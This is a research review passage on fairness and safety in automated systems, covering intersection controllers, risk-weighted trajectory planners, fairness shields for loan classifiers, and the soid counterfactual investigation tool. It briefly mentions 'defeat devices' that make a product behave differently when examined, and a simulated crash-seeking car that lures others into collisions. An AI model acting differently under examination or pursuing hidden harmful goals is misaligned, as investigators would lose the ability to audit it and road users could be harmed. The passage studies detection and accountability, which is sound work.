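Shi and colleagues set the filter's minimum safe distance at 2 metres, but vehicles passed within 14 centimetres of each other. The filter does not strictly guarantee the minimum distance, because it can relax this constraint so that its calculation always has a solution. The paper presents the small gaps as efficient use of space and concludes that fairness need not reduce safety. On a real road, however, a small error in a position reading could turn a 14-centimetre gap into a collision.

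Fairness may not have caused the near misses. The new controller let through more than twice as many vehicles as the all-way stop in heavy traffic and used different planning and steering. When heavy traffic came equally from all four roads, the new controller's smallest gap was 3.42 metres, almost the same as the baseline's, and it had no near misses. Isolating the effect of fairness would require running the same filter with an unfair way of choosing which vehicle goes.

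### When equal treatment competes with safety

The radio and intersection studies suggest that enforcing fairness endangers people when it limits something they need to stay safe, and that fairness conflicts less with safety when it only determines the order of actions that are already safe. An endangered car needs its radio messages to avoid a crash, so an equal share can be too small. A car waiting at an intersection is already safe, so letting another car go first only delays it.

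The radio results support the first half of this explanation fairly well. The researchers ran the same schemes with and without exceptions, and updates were more reliable when endangered cars could exceed their share. Equal shares did little harm in the moving traffic, where capacity was less scarce, so scarcity matters as well as the type of resource.

The evidence for the second half is weaker. Shi and colleagues' central program awarded turns without first checking that they were safe, and the filter then had to make them safe. Space in the middle of an intersection is also a safety-critical resource, and frequent changes of control may have put vehicles close together there. Their fairness measure could also hide conflict. Jain's index counts how often a vehicle received control, so a vehicle that the filter stopped immediately would still count as having had its turn.

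The intersection controller also depends on radio capacity, which was scarce in the radio studies. Every vehicle has to report its state to the central program, but the simulation does not model a crowded channel. If messages arrived late, the program could award turns fairly but based on old positions. A better test would simulate the controller and the radio channel together, and compare equal and unequal sharing of radio capacity under the same turn-taking rule.

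### Planning a path by everyone's risk

A car also distributes risk among road users when it chooses its path. Moving away from a lorry may bring it closer to a cyclist. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that makes this distribution explicit.

At each step the planner generates many paths. For each path it predicts where other road users will go, and multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do to each person. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, but not on age or sex. In a crash between road users A and B, the change in A's speed is proportional to B's share of their combined mass. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary 90 kg cyclist, the cyclist's speed changes by about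 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s. The formula for harm also treats cyclists and pedestrians as unprotected.

The planner rejects any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless no other path exists. It ranks the rest by comfort, progress and a weighted sum of these principles:

- Total risk: the average risk across all road users should be low.
- Equality: the differences between people's risks should be small.
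- The worst-off: the greatest harm that anyone could suffer should be small, however unlikely it is.
- Responsibility: the risk to people who created the danger counts for less.

These principles can conflict. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist closely or move out towards oncoming traffic. Passing closely gives the car's passenger a risk of 1 and the cyclist a risk of 5, in some small unit. Moving out gives each of them a risk of 4. The close pass has a lower average risk, 3 instead of 4, but the difference between the two people is 4 instead of 0. If both principles have a weight of 1 and everything else is equal, the weighted sum is 7 for the close pass and 4 for moving out. The planner chooses the lower sum and moves out, which reduces the cyclist's risk but raises the total risk from 6 to 8. It would pass closely if the weight on equality were below a quarter.

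Here, fairness concerns how risk itself is divided, so the formula contains a conflict between fairness and overall safety. Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights and say that society should agree on them.

The planner discounts the risk to road users according to their responsibility for it. For example, it might ignore half the risk to a pedestrian who runs into the road illegally when it calculates the average. The discount has to be divided by the number of road users, just as the total risk is. The formula printed in 2022 omits this division. Taken literally, it could reward the planner for endangering someone whose risk is heavily discounted, contrary to the paper's stated aim.

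The team compared this planner, using equal weights, with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of recorded and invented traffic situations, and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. People outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much lower risks with the ethical planner than with the selfish one, while the car's own risk rose only slightly. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car's occupants, because they suffer more harm in any crash.

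These figures partly reflect the method, since the planner chose paths to reduce the same estimated risks that the team then compared. The simulated accidents are a more independent check, and in them the ethical and selfish planners did similar harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The study therefore shows that a planner can redistribute estimated risk, but provides little evidence that doing so reduces injuries.

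### Later planners

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used the same measures of average risk, equality and worst harm to train a driving program by trial and error. The program earns rewards for steady progress and must keep its expected ethical cost below a limit. They trained it on recorded traffic from American cities and report that it reduced ethical risk more than the baselines did while still driving well.

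Two assumptions make the task easier than real driving. The program receives accurate information about everyone nearby, and it estimates the risk to pedestrians and cyclists using the paths they actually took next in the recording, with some random error added. A real car cannot know those paths in advance, and sudden movements by pedestrians are among the hardest things to predict.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for calculating risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in ahead. The overtaking car has a good view of the slower one and may calculate a low risk, but the slower car's driver hasn't seen it coming and is less certain what it will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner therefore estimates how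 predictable the automated car's movements are to each of the other road users, and includes that in their risk.

The system can minimise the car's own risk, the risk to other road users, or an average of the two. The researchers compared these settings in 683 scenarios. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, averaging raised that risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. Minimising only the risk to others performed worst overall, because it put the car at much greater risk and did not consistently protect others better than averaging did.

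At a T-junction, the selfish car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the averaging car let the vehicle pass first. But the averaging car was not always more cautious. At a merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other vehicles could predict its movements well, and slowed down for a larger gap when they could not.

These percentages are changes in the car's own estimates of everyone's risk. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high, because methods for predicting it are still early. The results support the claim that the point of view affects the calculation, but they can't show that real drivers would be safer or feel safer.

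### Traffic that does not react

In the studies by Geisslinger and colleagues and by Tolksdorf and colleagues, the simulated road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does. A real driver might brake when the car pulls out, or accelerate to stop it from merging, and either response would change who bears the risk.

People may also adapt over time. Geisslinger and colleagues discuss pedestrians who step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. The responsibility principle is partly meant to discourage this, but the team left it out of the 2,000 scenarios because the simulated road users could not respond to it. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating only automated vehicles that accept the central program's decisions. They leave mixed traffic with human drivers to future work.

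These studies consider fairness between vehicles, or between people inside and outside a car, but do not compare social groups. The valet parking model comes closest, because it assumes that children move more erratically than adults and older people less erratically, but Cano Córdoba does not report separate results for these age groups. A shield could therefore protect pedestrians well on average but children less well.

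The Technical University of Munich, where the 2022 planner was developed, announced plans to test it in street traffic with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023). People around the vehicle would react to it, but one vehicle could not drive far enough to show whether the planner prevents injuries.

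## Experiments on enforcing fairness over a series of decisions

Researchers have to invent the people in a driving simulation, but those who study fairness in lending or hiring can use records of real people. They feed these records one at a time to a classifier, a program that labels each applicant "accept" or "reject".

A classifier can be fair on average and still treat groups unequally in a particular series of decisions. Suppose it accepts every applicant with probability 1/2, whatever their group. If five people apply from each group, the acceptance rates will differ by more than 0.2 in 34% of series, just by chance. With 50 people from each group, they will differ by more than 0.1 in 27% of series. With 500 from each, a gap that large occurs in only about 0.1% of series. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2025) therefore separates the fairness of a decision maker's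 probabilities from the fairness of its outcomes so far, which are all that an applicant to a small lender experiences.

### Proving and monitoring fairness

Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews (2016), in *Fairness as a Program Property*, proposed proving a program fair before use, as engineers prove that a program never divides by zero. The proof requires a model of the population that gives the probability of each combination of traits. *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017) presented FairSquare, a tool that can check whether a program favours qualified people from one group over equally qualified people from another. If a hiring program considers applicants with two numerical traits, each applicant is a point on a plane, and those it would hire fill a region of it. FairSquare packs this region with rectangles and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the chance of being hired.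 Doing the same outside the region gives an upper bound. The tool adds rectangles until the bounds are tight enough to prove the program fair or unfair.

A later tool, VeriFair, draws random samples from the population model instead. *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) acknowledges that FairSquare's guarantee is stronger in theory, because FairSquare never gives a wrong answer. Either tool's result holds only for the population model. Even when the model is right, the result concerns probabilities, so a program that passes can still produce an unfair series of decisions by chance.

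Monitors don't need a population model because they estimate bias from live decisions. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) treats a bank and its applicants as a random process with unknown probabilities. After each loan decision, the monitor gives a range for the gap between groups, with a confidence level. The range narrows as decisions accumulate, and each update took less than a millisecond in the experiments.

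A 95% confidence guarantee can be pointwise or uniform. If it is pointwise, the range has a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment. If it is uniform, there is a 95% chance that the range contains the true gap at every moment. Cano and colleagues point out that a pointwise monitor that runs forever will almost surely be wrong at least once. An auditor who intends to act on the first alarm therefore needs a uniform guarantee, although its ranges are wider.

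Cano and colleagues prove that no monitor can predict long-run outcomes without assumptions about how the decision maker may change. Their example is a lender that rejects its first thousand applicants and then accepts everyone. During those thousand decisions, it looks the same as a lender that will reject people forever. A monitor also only issues warnings, so applicants may be treated unfairly before anyone corrects the bias.

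### How a fairness shield chooses

In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) moved from warnings to enforcement. The paper is the basis for the fairness shields in Cano Córdoba's thesis. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, the classifier's recommendation, and the cost of changing that recommendation, but none of the applicant's other characteristics. It then issues the final decision.

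The gap must be at most κ after T decisions in every possible series. The designers want the shield with the lowest expected total cost among those that guarantee this.

A program computes this shield by working backwards from the last decision. Write v(h) for the lowest expected cost still to come after a history h. At the end of the series, v(h) is zero if the gap is within κ and infinite if it is not. Before the end,

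v(h) = Σ θ(x) × min{v(h, follow), c + v(h, change)}.

The sum runs over every possible next input x, θ(x) is the probability of x, and c is the cost of changing the recommendation in x. The infinite value makes the fairness limit a hard constraint, because no saving can offset it.

A series of two applicants can be worked out by hand. Suppose κ is 0.2 and each applicant is equally likely to come from group A or B. The classifier recommends accepting 80% of applicants from A and 20% from B. Half of its recommendations are borderline and cost 1 to change, while the other half are clear and cost 9, for an average of 5. If both applicants come from the same group, the shield counts the gap as zero. If they come from different groups, it must accept both or reject both.

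Suppose the first applicant is from A and the shield accepts. There is a 1/2 chance that the second is from B, in which case the shield must accept again. The classifier recommends rejecting 80% of applicants from B, so the expected cost is ½ × 0.8 × 5 = 2. If the shield rejects the first applicant, it must also reject a second applicant from B. That contradicts only 20% of recommendations, so the expected cost is ½ × 0.2 × 5 = 0.5. The shield compares these totals:

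| Recommendation for a first applicant from A | Cost of following it | Cost of changing it | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept, borderline | 2 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Reject |
| Accept, clear | 2 | 9 + 0.5 = 9.5 | Accept |
| Reject, borderline | 0.5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Reject |
| Reject, clear | 0.5 | 9 + 2 = 11 | Reject |

The results for B are the mirror image, so the shield accepts a borderline applicant whom the classifier would reject. The expected cost at the start is 0.8 × (1.5 + 2)/2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.5. A shield that never changed the first recommendation would have an expected cost of 1.7.

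To make this saving, the shield rejects the borderline applicant from A before any gap exists. If the second applicant is also from A, the rejection achieves nothing.

Working through every history this way is impossible for long series. Even with a single cost, each step has four possible inputs and two possible decisions, which gives about 10⁹⁰ histories for 100 applicants. However, demographic parity depends only on how many people from each group have applied and how many of those the shield has accepted. Histories with the same four counts have the same future cost, so the program stores one value for each combination of counts. There are about 4.6 million combinations for 100 applicants, and the number grows roughly with the fourth power of T instead of exponentially.

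Researchers disagree on how much the shield's designers need to know about the applicants. Henzinger and colleagues say that such shields require precise knowledge of the probabilities. Cano Córdoba replies in effect that wrong probabilities affect only the cost, and that the fairness limit still holds as long as they don't rule out an input that can occur. This follows from the formula, because a wrong but nonzero θ(x) changes finite costs but cannot make an infinite value finite.

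A more basic objection is that the shield needs each applicant's protected attribute, such as race or sex, to update its counters, even if the attribute is hidden from the classifier. Cano Córdoba suggests that a trusted third party could provide the shield, since it works without knowledge of the classifier. The company might then not have to handle the attribute itself, but the final decision would still depend on it. In the example, the shield rejects a borderline first applicant from A whom the classifier recommends, but accepts one from B with the same recommendation and the same cost. It therefore enforces group fairness by breaking the rule that an applicant's group must not affect the decision.

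### Tests on four datasets

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets: Adult, for predicting income; Bank Marketing and German Credit, which they used for credit decisions; and COMPAS, which covers reoffending. They grouped people by race, gender or age. For each grouping, they trained one classifier only for accuracy and four with methods that also penalise unfairness. Each series had 100 people for demographic parity and 75 for equal opportunity. They set limits from 0.05 to 0.2 and ran each setting 30 times.

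| | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity: runs over the limit | 42–44% | 0% |
| Demographic parity: average gap as a multiple of the limit | 1.22 | 0.46 |
| Equal opportunity: runs over the limit | 65% | 0% |
| Equal opportunity: average gap as a multiple of the limit | 2.76 | 0.27 |

The first row has a range because the paper gives 44% in its text and 42.46% in its table. The zeros follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the software works. The unshielded results are more informative because they include the classifiers trained for fairness. Such training can also improve one measure while worsening another. On the Adult data divided by gender, one method cut the demographic parity gap from 16.5 percentage points to 0.2 but raised the equal opportunity gap from 9.6 to 32.8.

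Computing a shield for demographic parity took about a second and 30 megabytes of memory. A shield for equal opportunity took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes, because it needs two more counters to handle people's true outcomes, which it receives only after each decision. The datasets include these outcomes even for rejected people. A real lender could not provide that information, so the equal opportunity results describe a best case.

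The shields made the classifiers less accurate at predicting the recorded outcomes. The table shows the average loss for classifiers trained purely for accuracy:

| Data and groups | Demographic parity, limit 0.1 | Demographic parity, limit 0.2 | Equal opportunity, limit 0.1 | Equal opportunity, limit 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 1.9% | 0.6% | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 8.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
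| COMPAS, race | 1.0% | 0.3% | 18.9% | 11.1% |
| German Credit, gender | 0.5% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 24.6% |

Enforcing demographic parity usually reduced accuracy only a little, but the 54.4% loss on the German data would make the shielded system much less accurate than approving everyone. The unshielded classifier was right about 75% of the time. The paper defines the loss as a difference in accuracy, which would leave the shielded system right about 21% of the time, while the thesis defines it as a relative loss, which would leave about 34%. Because 70% of the people in this dataset have the favourable outcome, a lender that approved everyone would be right 70% of the time and would have no equal opportunity gap.

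The assumed probabilities may explain this result. Cano and colleagues computed the shields as if the classifier were equally likely to recommend acceptance or rejection. On that assumption, rejecting everyone counts as no worse than accepting everyone, although it is much less accurate when most applicants deserve acceptance. The fairness guarantee holds even if the probabilities are poorly estimated, but the shielded decisions may then be of little use.

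The two accounts of the experiments also differ on the cost of a change. According to the paper, every change cost 1, while Cano Córdoba says the cost was the classifier's confidence in its recommendation. Their tables of results are the same, so the experiments can't establish whether costs based on confidence protect the strongest applicants from being overruled.

### Enforcing the limit in every period

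A company that hires all year may have to meet the limit both each quarter and over the whole year. Restarting the same shield every quarter doesn't guarantee this, for the same reason as in the earlier example of monthly hiring. Cano and colleagues tested this restart against two alternatives.

One alternative is to keep both groups' acceptance rates within a fixed band no wider than κ. Each period must then contain enough people from each group for the shield to steer the rates into the band. The proof requires at least ten people from each group for a band of width 0.1, and at least 20 for a width of 0.05. In the Bank Marketing data, the smaller age group makes up 2.6% of the population, so a period of 50 people typically contains one or two of them.

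The dynamic alternative computes a new shield at the start of each period, using the counters from all earlier periods. This lets it correct past imbalances and avoid unnecessary changes, but a guarantee is still not always possible. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and a company has accepted one of two applicants from A and 49 of 98 from B. In the next period of 100, the first 99 applicants are all from B. If the last one is also from B, the rate in A stays at 1/2, so the rate in B must be between 0.45 and 0.55. If the last one is from A, the rate in A becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and the rate in B must be below 0.39 or above 0.61. No rate in B works in both cases. (Cano Córdoba sets the limit at 0.1 in his version of this example, but a rate of 0.42 in B would then work.)

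The proof for dynamic shields excludes such cases with the condition

1/n_A + 1/n_B ≤ κ + g,

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of people from each group by the end of the new period, and g is the gap at its start. If it becomes certain that a period will fail its condition, a band or dynamic shield can stop intervening until the next period. Cano Córdoba says that it "gives up". An outsider who knows only that the company has a fairness shield would not find out that it was inactive.

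The researchers ran each type for ten periods of 50 people, with 20 runs per setting:

| Shield | Demographic parity: condition met | Demographic parity: limit met | Equal opportunity: condition met | Equal opportunity: limit met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same shield restarted | 0% | 95.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed band | 43.8% | 83.1% | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| Dynamic | 100% | 100% | 49.8% | 100% |

The restarted shield did well even though the condition for its guarantee never held, so its results show only how it performed on these datasets. The band had the strongest reasoning behind it but did worst because it was often inactive. It also reduced accuracy the most when it acted. With the Adult data divided by gender and a demographic parity limit of 0.1, accuracy fell by 11.9% with the band, 3.4% with the restarted shield and 1.4% with the dynamic shield.

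Dynamic shields need computing time at the start of every period. Cano and colleagues consider this acceptable in banking but not in online advertising, where decisions must be fast. All the experiments assume that the mix of applicants stays the same. If a lender's decisions affect who applies later, for instance because rejected people stop applying, the costs could change and a series of decisions that seems fair could increase inequality over time.

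### Random corrections with energy shields

The original fairness shields may leave the classifier alone for a long time and then overrule it completely as the limit approaches. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) propose a gentler method, an energy shield that intervenes at random, with a probability that grows with the unfairness of past decisions.

Their simplest case is a website that shows each visitor an advert from one of two companies. Suppose both companies pay the same, so each should get half the adverts, but the software picks company A with probability p = 0.3. Write M for A's share so far. The designer chooses a pivot and an energy function ζ(M), which is zero at the pivot, increases on both sides of it, and never exceeds 1. When M is at or below the pivot, the shield keeps every choice of A and replaces a choice of B with probability ζ(M).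 The next advert is then A's with probability

p + (1 − p) × ζ(M).

Above the pivot, the shield replaces choices of A instead, and the probability is p × (1 − ζ(M)). After visitor t has seen an advert, the share becomes

M_t = M_{t−1} + (Z_t − M_{t−1})/t,

where Z_t is 1 if the advert was A's and 0 if it was B's. Suppose A has had four of the first ten adverts and ζ(0.4) is 0.5. The next advert is A's with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. If A gets it, its share rises to 0.4 + 0.6/11, or about 0.45.

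In the long run, the share settles where it equals the probability that the next advert is A's. For it to settle at 0.5, ζ(0.5) must be 2/7, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5. The pivot must be above 0.5, because a pivot at exactly 0.5 would leave the share somewhere between 0.3 and 0.5. The shield therefore keeps replacing one advert in five even when the share is 0.5, since the software's bias would lower the share again if it stopped.

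Cano and colleagues prove that with this value of ζ, the share converges to the target with probability 1. This is a liveness guarantee, so it sets no date by which the share must reach the target and stay there. They also prove a short-term guarantee. For a target of 0.5 and a tolerated range of 0.4 to 0.6, the probability of being outside the range after t decisions is at most

2 × e^(−t/3200).

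This bound is above 1, and so useless, for the first 2,200 decisions. It falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The theorem also requires p to lie within the tolerated range, so it would not cover the website above. Because the bound is weak early on, the design program calculates the risk for early decisions exactly and uses the formula only for the distant future. The exact calculation requires knowing p. If p is unknown but fixed, the shield can estimate it and still converge to the target. If p keeps changing, the paper's only guarantee is that the share will end up within a range.

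The same method works for two groups of applicants. Suppose a classifier accepts 70% of applicants from group A and 40% from group B, and the target gap is zero. The shield must then intervene with probability 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. It rejects 23% of the applicants from A whom the classifier would accept, and accepts 23% of those from B whom the classifier would reject. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of 54%.

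The researchers compared energy shields with the restarted and dynamic shields on 18 combinations of dataset, group and classifier, with 500 people in each:

| Average over 18 combinations | Energy | Restarted | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Gap at the end | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Changed decisions | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The comparison favours energy shields on the final gap because their long-term target was 0.075, while the older shields only had to stay within 0.15. The dynamic shield met its looser limit on average, with a quarter as many changes as the energy shield. The energy shield did not always reach its target within 500 decisions, and for one classifier on the German data divided by gender, the final gap was 0.095. In a separate test with the simple advert setting, the older shields had the stricter target too, and they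 had to intervene more than the energy shield.

Random correction has a drawback that these averages don't show. Energy shields ignore the classifier's confidence, so an outstanding applicant is as likely to lose a place as a borderline one. The shields do give two applicants from the same group with the same recommendation the same odds if they apply at the same moment, but one may still get the job and the other not, purely by chance.

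### Explaining an overruled recommendation

The original shields don't use chance, but they can treat identical applicants differently because of decisions about other people. In Cano Córdoba's example, a company will consider 50 applicants, with a limit of 0.2 on the gap between two groups' acceptance rates. After 48 decisions, it has accepted 12 of 24 applicants from group A and 17 of 24 from group B, a gap of 0.208. The next applicant is from B, and the classifier recommends acceptance.

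If the shield accepts this applicant, the rate in B becomes 18/25. It must then accept the last applicant if they are from A and reject them if they are from B, however qualified they are. If it rejects this applicant, the rate in B becomes 17/25, and it can follow any recommendation about the last one. The shield compares the cost of rejecting this applicant with the expected cost of overruling the next recommendation, so it may reject a borderline applicant.

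If the company had accepted 16 people from B instead of 17, accepting the same applicant would bring the rate in B to 17/25. The shield could then follow any final recommendation, so it would accept the applicant. One earlier decision about another person can therefore determine whether this applicant gets the job.

An overruled applicant could reasonably ask for an explanation. Citing the weak points in their application would be misleading, because the classifier recommended them despite these. An accurate explanation would have to mention their group, the numbers already accepted, the low cost of changing the recommendation and, with an energy shield, a random draw. None of this would help them make a better application next time.

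Decisions made with a shield can still be investigated. The original kind follows a fixed table, so an investigator with the counters, the three inputs and the table can recompute any decision exactly, which most classifiers don't allow. For an energy shield, the audit record must also contain the energy function and the random draw, and the company would need a way to prove that it didn't repeat the draw until it got the result it wanted. For repeated periods, the record should include when a shield stopped intervening.

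The rejection resulted from the fairness measure, the limit, the number of decisions and the costs, so whoever chose those settings has the most to justify. If the audit record omits their names and reasons, an auditor could recompute the decision and see how the rejection happened, but not who was responsible for the policy behind it.

Cano Córdoba suggests that where human experts make the final decision, a shield could adjust the classifier's recommendations before the experts see them. An expert could then consider the whole application and explain the outcome. But the expert could depart from the adjusted recommendations, so the shield would no longer guarantee the fairness limit. If the company showed only the adjusted recommendation, the expert might also explain the outcome to the applicant without knowing that the classifier had originally recommended the opposite.

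## Reconstructing an automated decision after harm

An investigator with the right records can recompute a fairness shield's decision from a fixed table. A self-driving car's decision depends on many more inputs, and recomputing it shows only what the car did. To find out why, the investigator has to work out what the car would have done in other circumstances.

### Causes, responsibility and blame

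The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the event. This test fails when there is a backup. Suppose a car's planning software brakes hard and the car behind hits it. If the planner hadn't braked, the car's shield would have braked a moment later, with the same result. By the simple test, the planner's braking did not cause the collision.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in *Causes and Explanations* that handles such cases. Under Halpern's revised version, in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), an investigator may hold some facts fixed as they actually were and then change the event. In this example, if the investigator holds fixed that the shield did not brake and removes the planner's braking, the car keeps moving and nobody hits it, so the planner's braking was a cause.

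In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) calls the Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation by far the most influential, but adds that dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. Whether an event counts as a cause also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2011) accept that judgments of actual causation are therefore subjective.

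Causation in this sense is all or nothing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add degrees of responsibility. An event's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch sides before one voter could reverse the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. According to the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), this measure predicted people's attributions better than two rival models did.

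A person's degree of blame is their average responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose an engineer switches off a warning, believing there is a 10% chance that doing so will be decisive and a 90% chance that it will make no difference. The engineer's degree of blame is 0.1, even if switching off the warning turns out to have been decisive.

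In 2010, Ralf Küsters, Tomasz Truderung and Andreas Vogt defined accountability differently, for security protocols such as those used in electronic voting. The protocol states what each party must do, and a judge, which may be a computer program, decides whom to blame. The system is accountable if the judge never blames anyone who followed the protocol, and always blames at least one party who broke it when the protocol fails to achieve its goal. This works only where every party has written duties. For the RSS driving rules, the second requirement would in effect mean that every accident has a responsible party, and whether that is true is still an open problem.

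### From a car's log to a formula

To apply these definitions, an investigator must be able to find out what a system would have done. Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid for this purpose. The investigator first picks the critical moment, and soid turns the log entries for that moment into equations. In the intersection crash, for example, the equations set the other car's position to 1.376 and its signal to "right".

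The investigator keeps all these equations for a factual question. For a counterfactual question, the investigator replaces some of them with other values or a range, such as any position from 1.0 to 1.5. The tool also excludes the situation that occurred, so that this situation cannot determine the answer.

The next step is symbolic execution, which runs the car's real code with symbols in place of the values left open. At each branch in the code, a solver checks which directions are possible under the investigator's conditions, and the tool follows every possible one. Suppose the car is programmed to enter an intersection if the other car is signalling right or is at least 20 metres away, and otherwise to wait. If the investigator fixes the distance at 10 metres and leaves the signal open, the tool finds one path where the other car is signalling right and the car enters, and another where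 it isn't and the car waits.

The tool combines these paths into one formula and passes it to the solver. To answer "Would the car have entered whatever the signal?", the solver searches for a permitted situation in which the car doesn't enter. If none existed, the solver would prove that the answer is yes. Here it finds one, such as a left-turn signal, so the answer is no. The same situation shows that the answer to "Might the car have waited?" is yes. For both questions, the investigator receives the full situation that the solver found.

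The investigator adds each answer to a list of established facts and uses it to choose the next question, as a lawyer does in cross-examination. The investigator also decides when to stop asking and what the facts imply about fault.

soid freezes the surroundings at the critical moment and examines only the decision, so the investigator doesn't need a model of other drivers, and the reality gap that weakens other proofs matters less. However, soid can't establish whether a different decision would have prevented the crash, because that depends on what the other driver would have done next.

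The answers also hold only if the logs and code came from the car that crashed. A manufacturer could hand over different code, or build in a "defeat device" that makes a product behave differently when examined. Secure logging reduces this risk. The current tool also assumes that the program makes no random choices.

### Two questions for three cars

Judson and colleagues tested soid on three simulated cars that ran the same C code but had learned from different rewards. The "standard" car was rewarded for speed and heavily penalised for crashing. The "impatient" car was rewarded only for speed, and the "pathological" car mainly for crashes. In the logged situation, all three enter the intersection. A verbal explanation might not distinguish the standard car from the pathological one, since both cars could generate the same one: going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring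 the car closer to its goal.

Two counterfactual questions separate them:

| Car | Might a different turn signal have led it to stay still? | Had it arrived first, with the other car not signalling a turn, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable (standard) | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Crash-seeking (pathological) | No | Yes |

The reasonable car relied on the signal, while the impatient car would have gone regardless of it. The crash-seeking car waits when it could safely go first, to lure the other car into its path.

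The second query in the experiment was broader than the second question in the table. It allowed any turn signal and any position of the other car between 1.0 and 1.5, and checked whether the car would ever stay still. The answer for the reasonable car changed to yes because the broader query includes every situation in the first question. The pairs of answers for the three cars still differed: yes and yes, no and no, and no and yes.

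However, a harmless car could produce the same answers as the crash-seeking one. Suppose a car ignores turn signals but gives way whenever the other car is slightly closer than it was in the log. Changing the signal alone would never make it wait, but changing the position would. An investigator would have to examine the situation the solver found and ask narrower questions to rule this out. The test shows that soid can distinguish three known cars, which is easier than identifying the purpose of an unknown one.

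Most queries took less than 20 seconds:

| Query | Paths through the code | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| What the car actually did | 1 | 4.2 s |
| Any turn signal | 3 | 7.7–7.8 s |
| Any turn signal, with an irrelevant third car in the log | 3 | 16.3–16.7 s |
| Any turn signal and a range of positions | 19 | 139–280 s |

Judson and colleagues report that "would" and "might" questions took almost the same time, although proving something about every case is usually harder. This is true of the queries about signals alone. When a query included a range of positions, the times for the same car differed by up to 70%, and the query took roughly 20 to 30 times as long as one about signals alone. An investigator who varied the positions and speeds of several cars at once could wait much longer.

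### Faults outside the decision model

Because soid analyses the whole program, it can also expose errors outside the part that makes the decision. Judson and colleagues trained a decision tree to classify patients' health risk, using body mass index (BMI) among other inputs. The program calculated BMI as if the data were in kilograms and metres, but they were in pounds and inches. Although the tree was correct, this error caused the program to label a high-risk patient as low-risk.

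The patient weighed about 250 pounds. At a height of 70 inches, for example, the correct BMI would be about 36, but the program would calculate 250/70², or about 0.05. A method that examined only the tree would find nothing wrong, because low risk is the right label for a BMI that low.

The investigator asked whether any weight would have led to a high-risk label, and the solver took four seconds to find one. That result doesn't reveal the error by itself, since a correct program should also give a high-risk label at some weight. The weight the solver found would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report it. With the wrong units, a 70-inch patient would need to weigh 147,000 pounds to reach a BMI of 30, and an investigator who saw a figure like that would check the units.

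Judson and colleagues also describe, without testing it, how such questions could divide responsibility between machines. In their example, a pedestrian crosses against the signal, hidden from a self-driving car by a truck. A roadside system mistakes the pedestrian for a cyclist and sends the car a warning. The car's own sensors identify the pedestrian too late to avoid a crash. If the car braked when it received the warning, and would have braked harder if warned of a pedestrian, the roadside system's mistake mattered. If the car ignored the warning and would have ignored a correct one too, the mistake made little difference, and the car is at fault rather than the roadside system.

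### Agency and the intention quotient

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes two measures of how strongly a program's behaviour tended towards the harm, which yes-or-no answers do not measure. The paper represents the traffic as a Markov decision process and the car's program as a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. For each state, an analysis program calculates three probabilities of reaching the harmful outcome: the highest possible under any policy, the lowest possible, and the one under the car's actual policy.

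Agency is the gap between the highest and the lowest. The intention quotient is the actual policy's position within that gap:

quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Suppose the highest probability of hitting a pedestrian is 0.9, the lowest is 0.1, and the car's policy gives 0.7. Agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. The car had a lot of influence over whether a collision happened, and its policy put the probability three quarters of the way from the lowest value to the highest.

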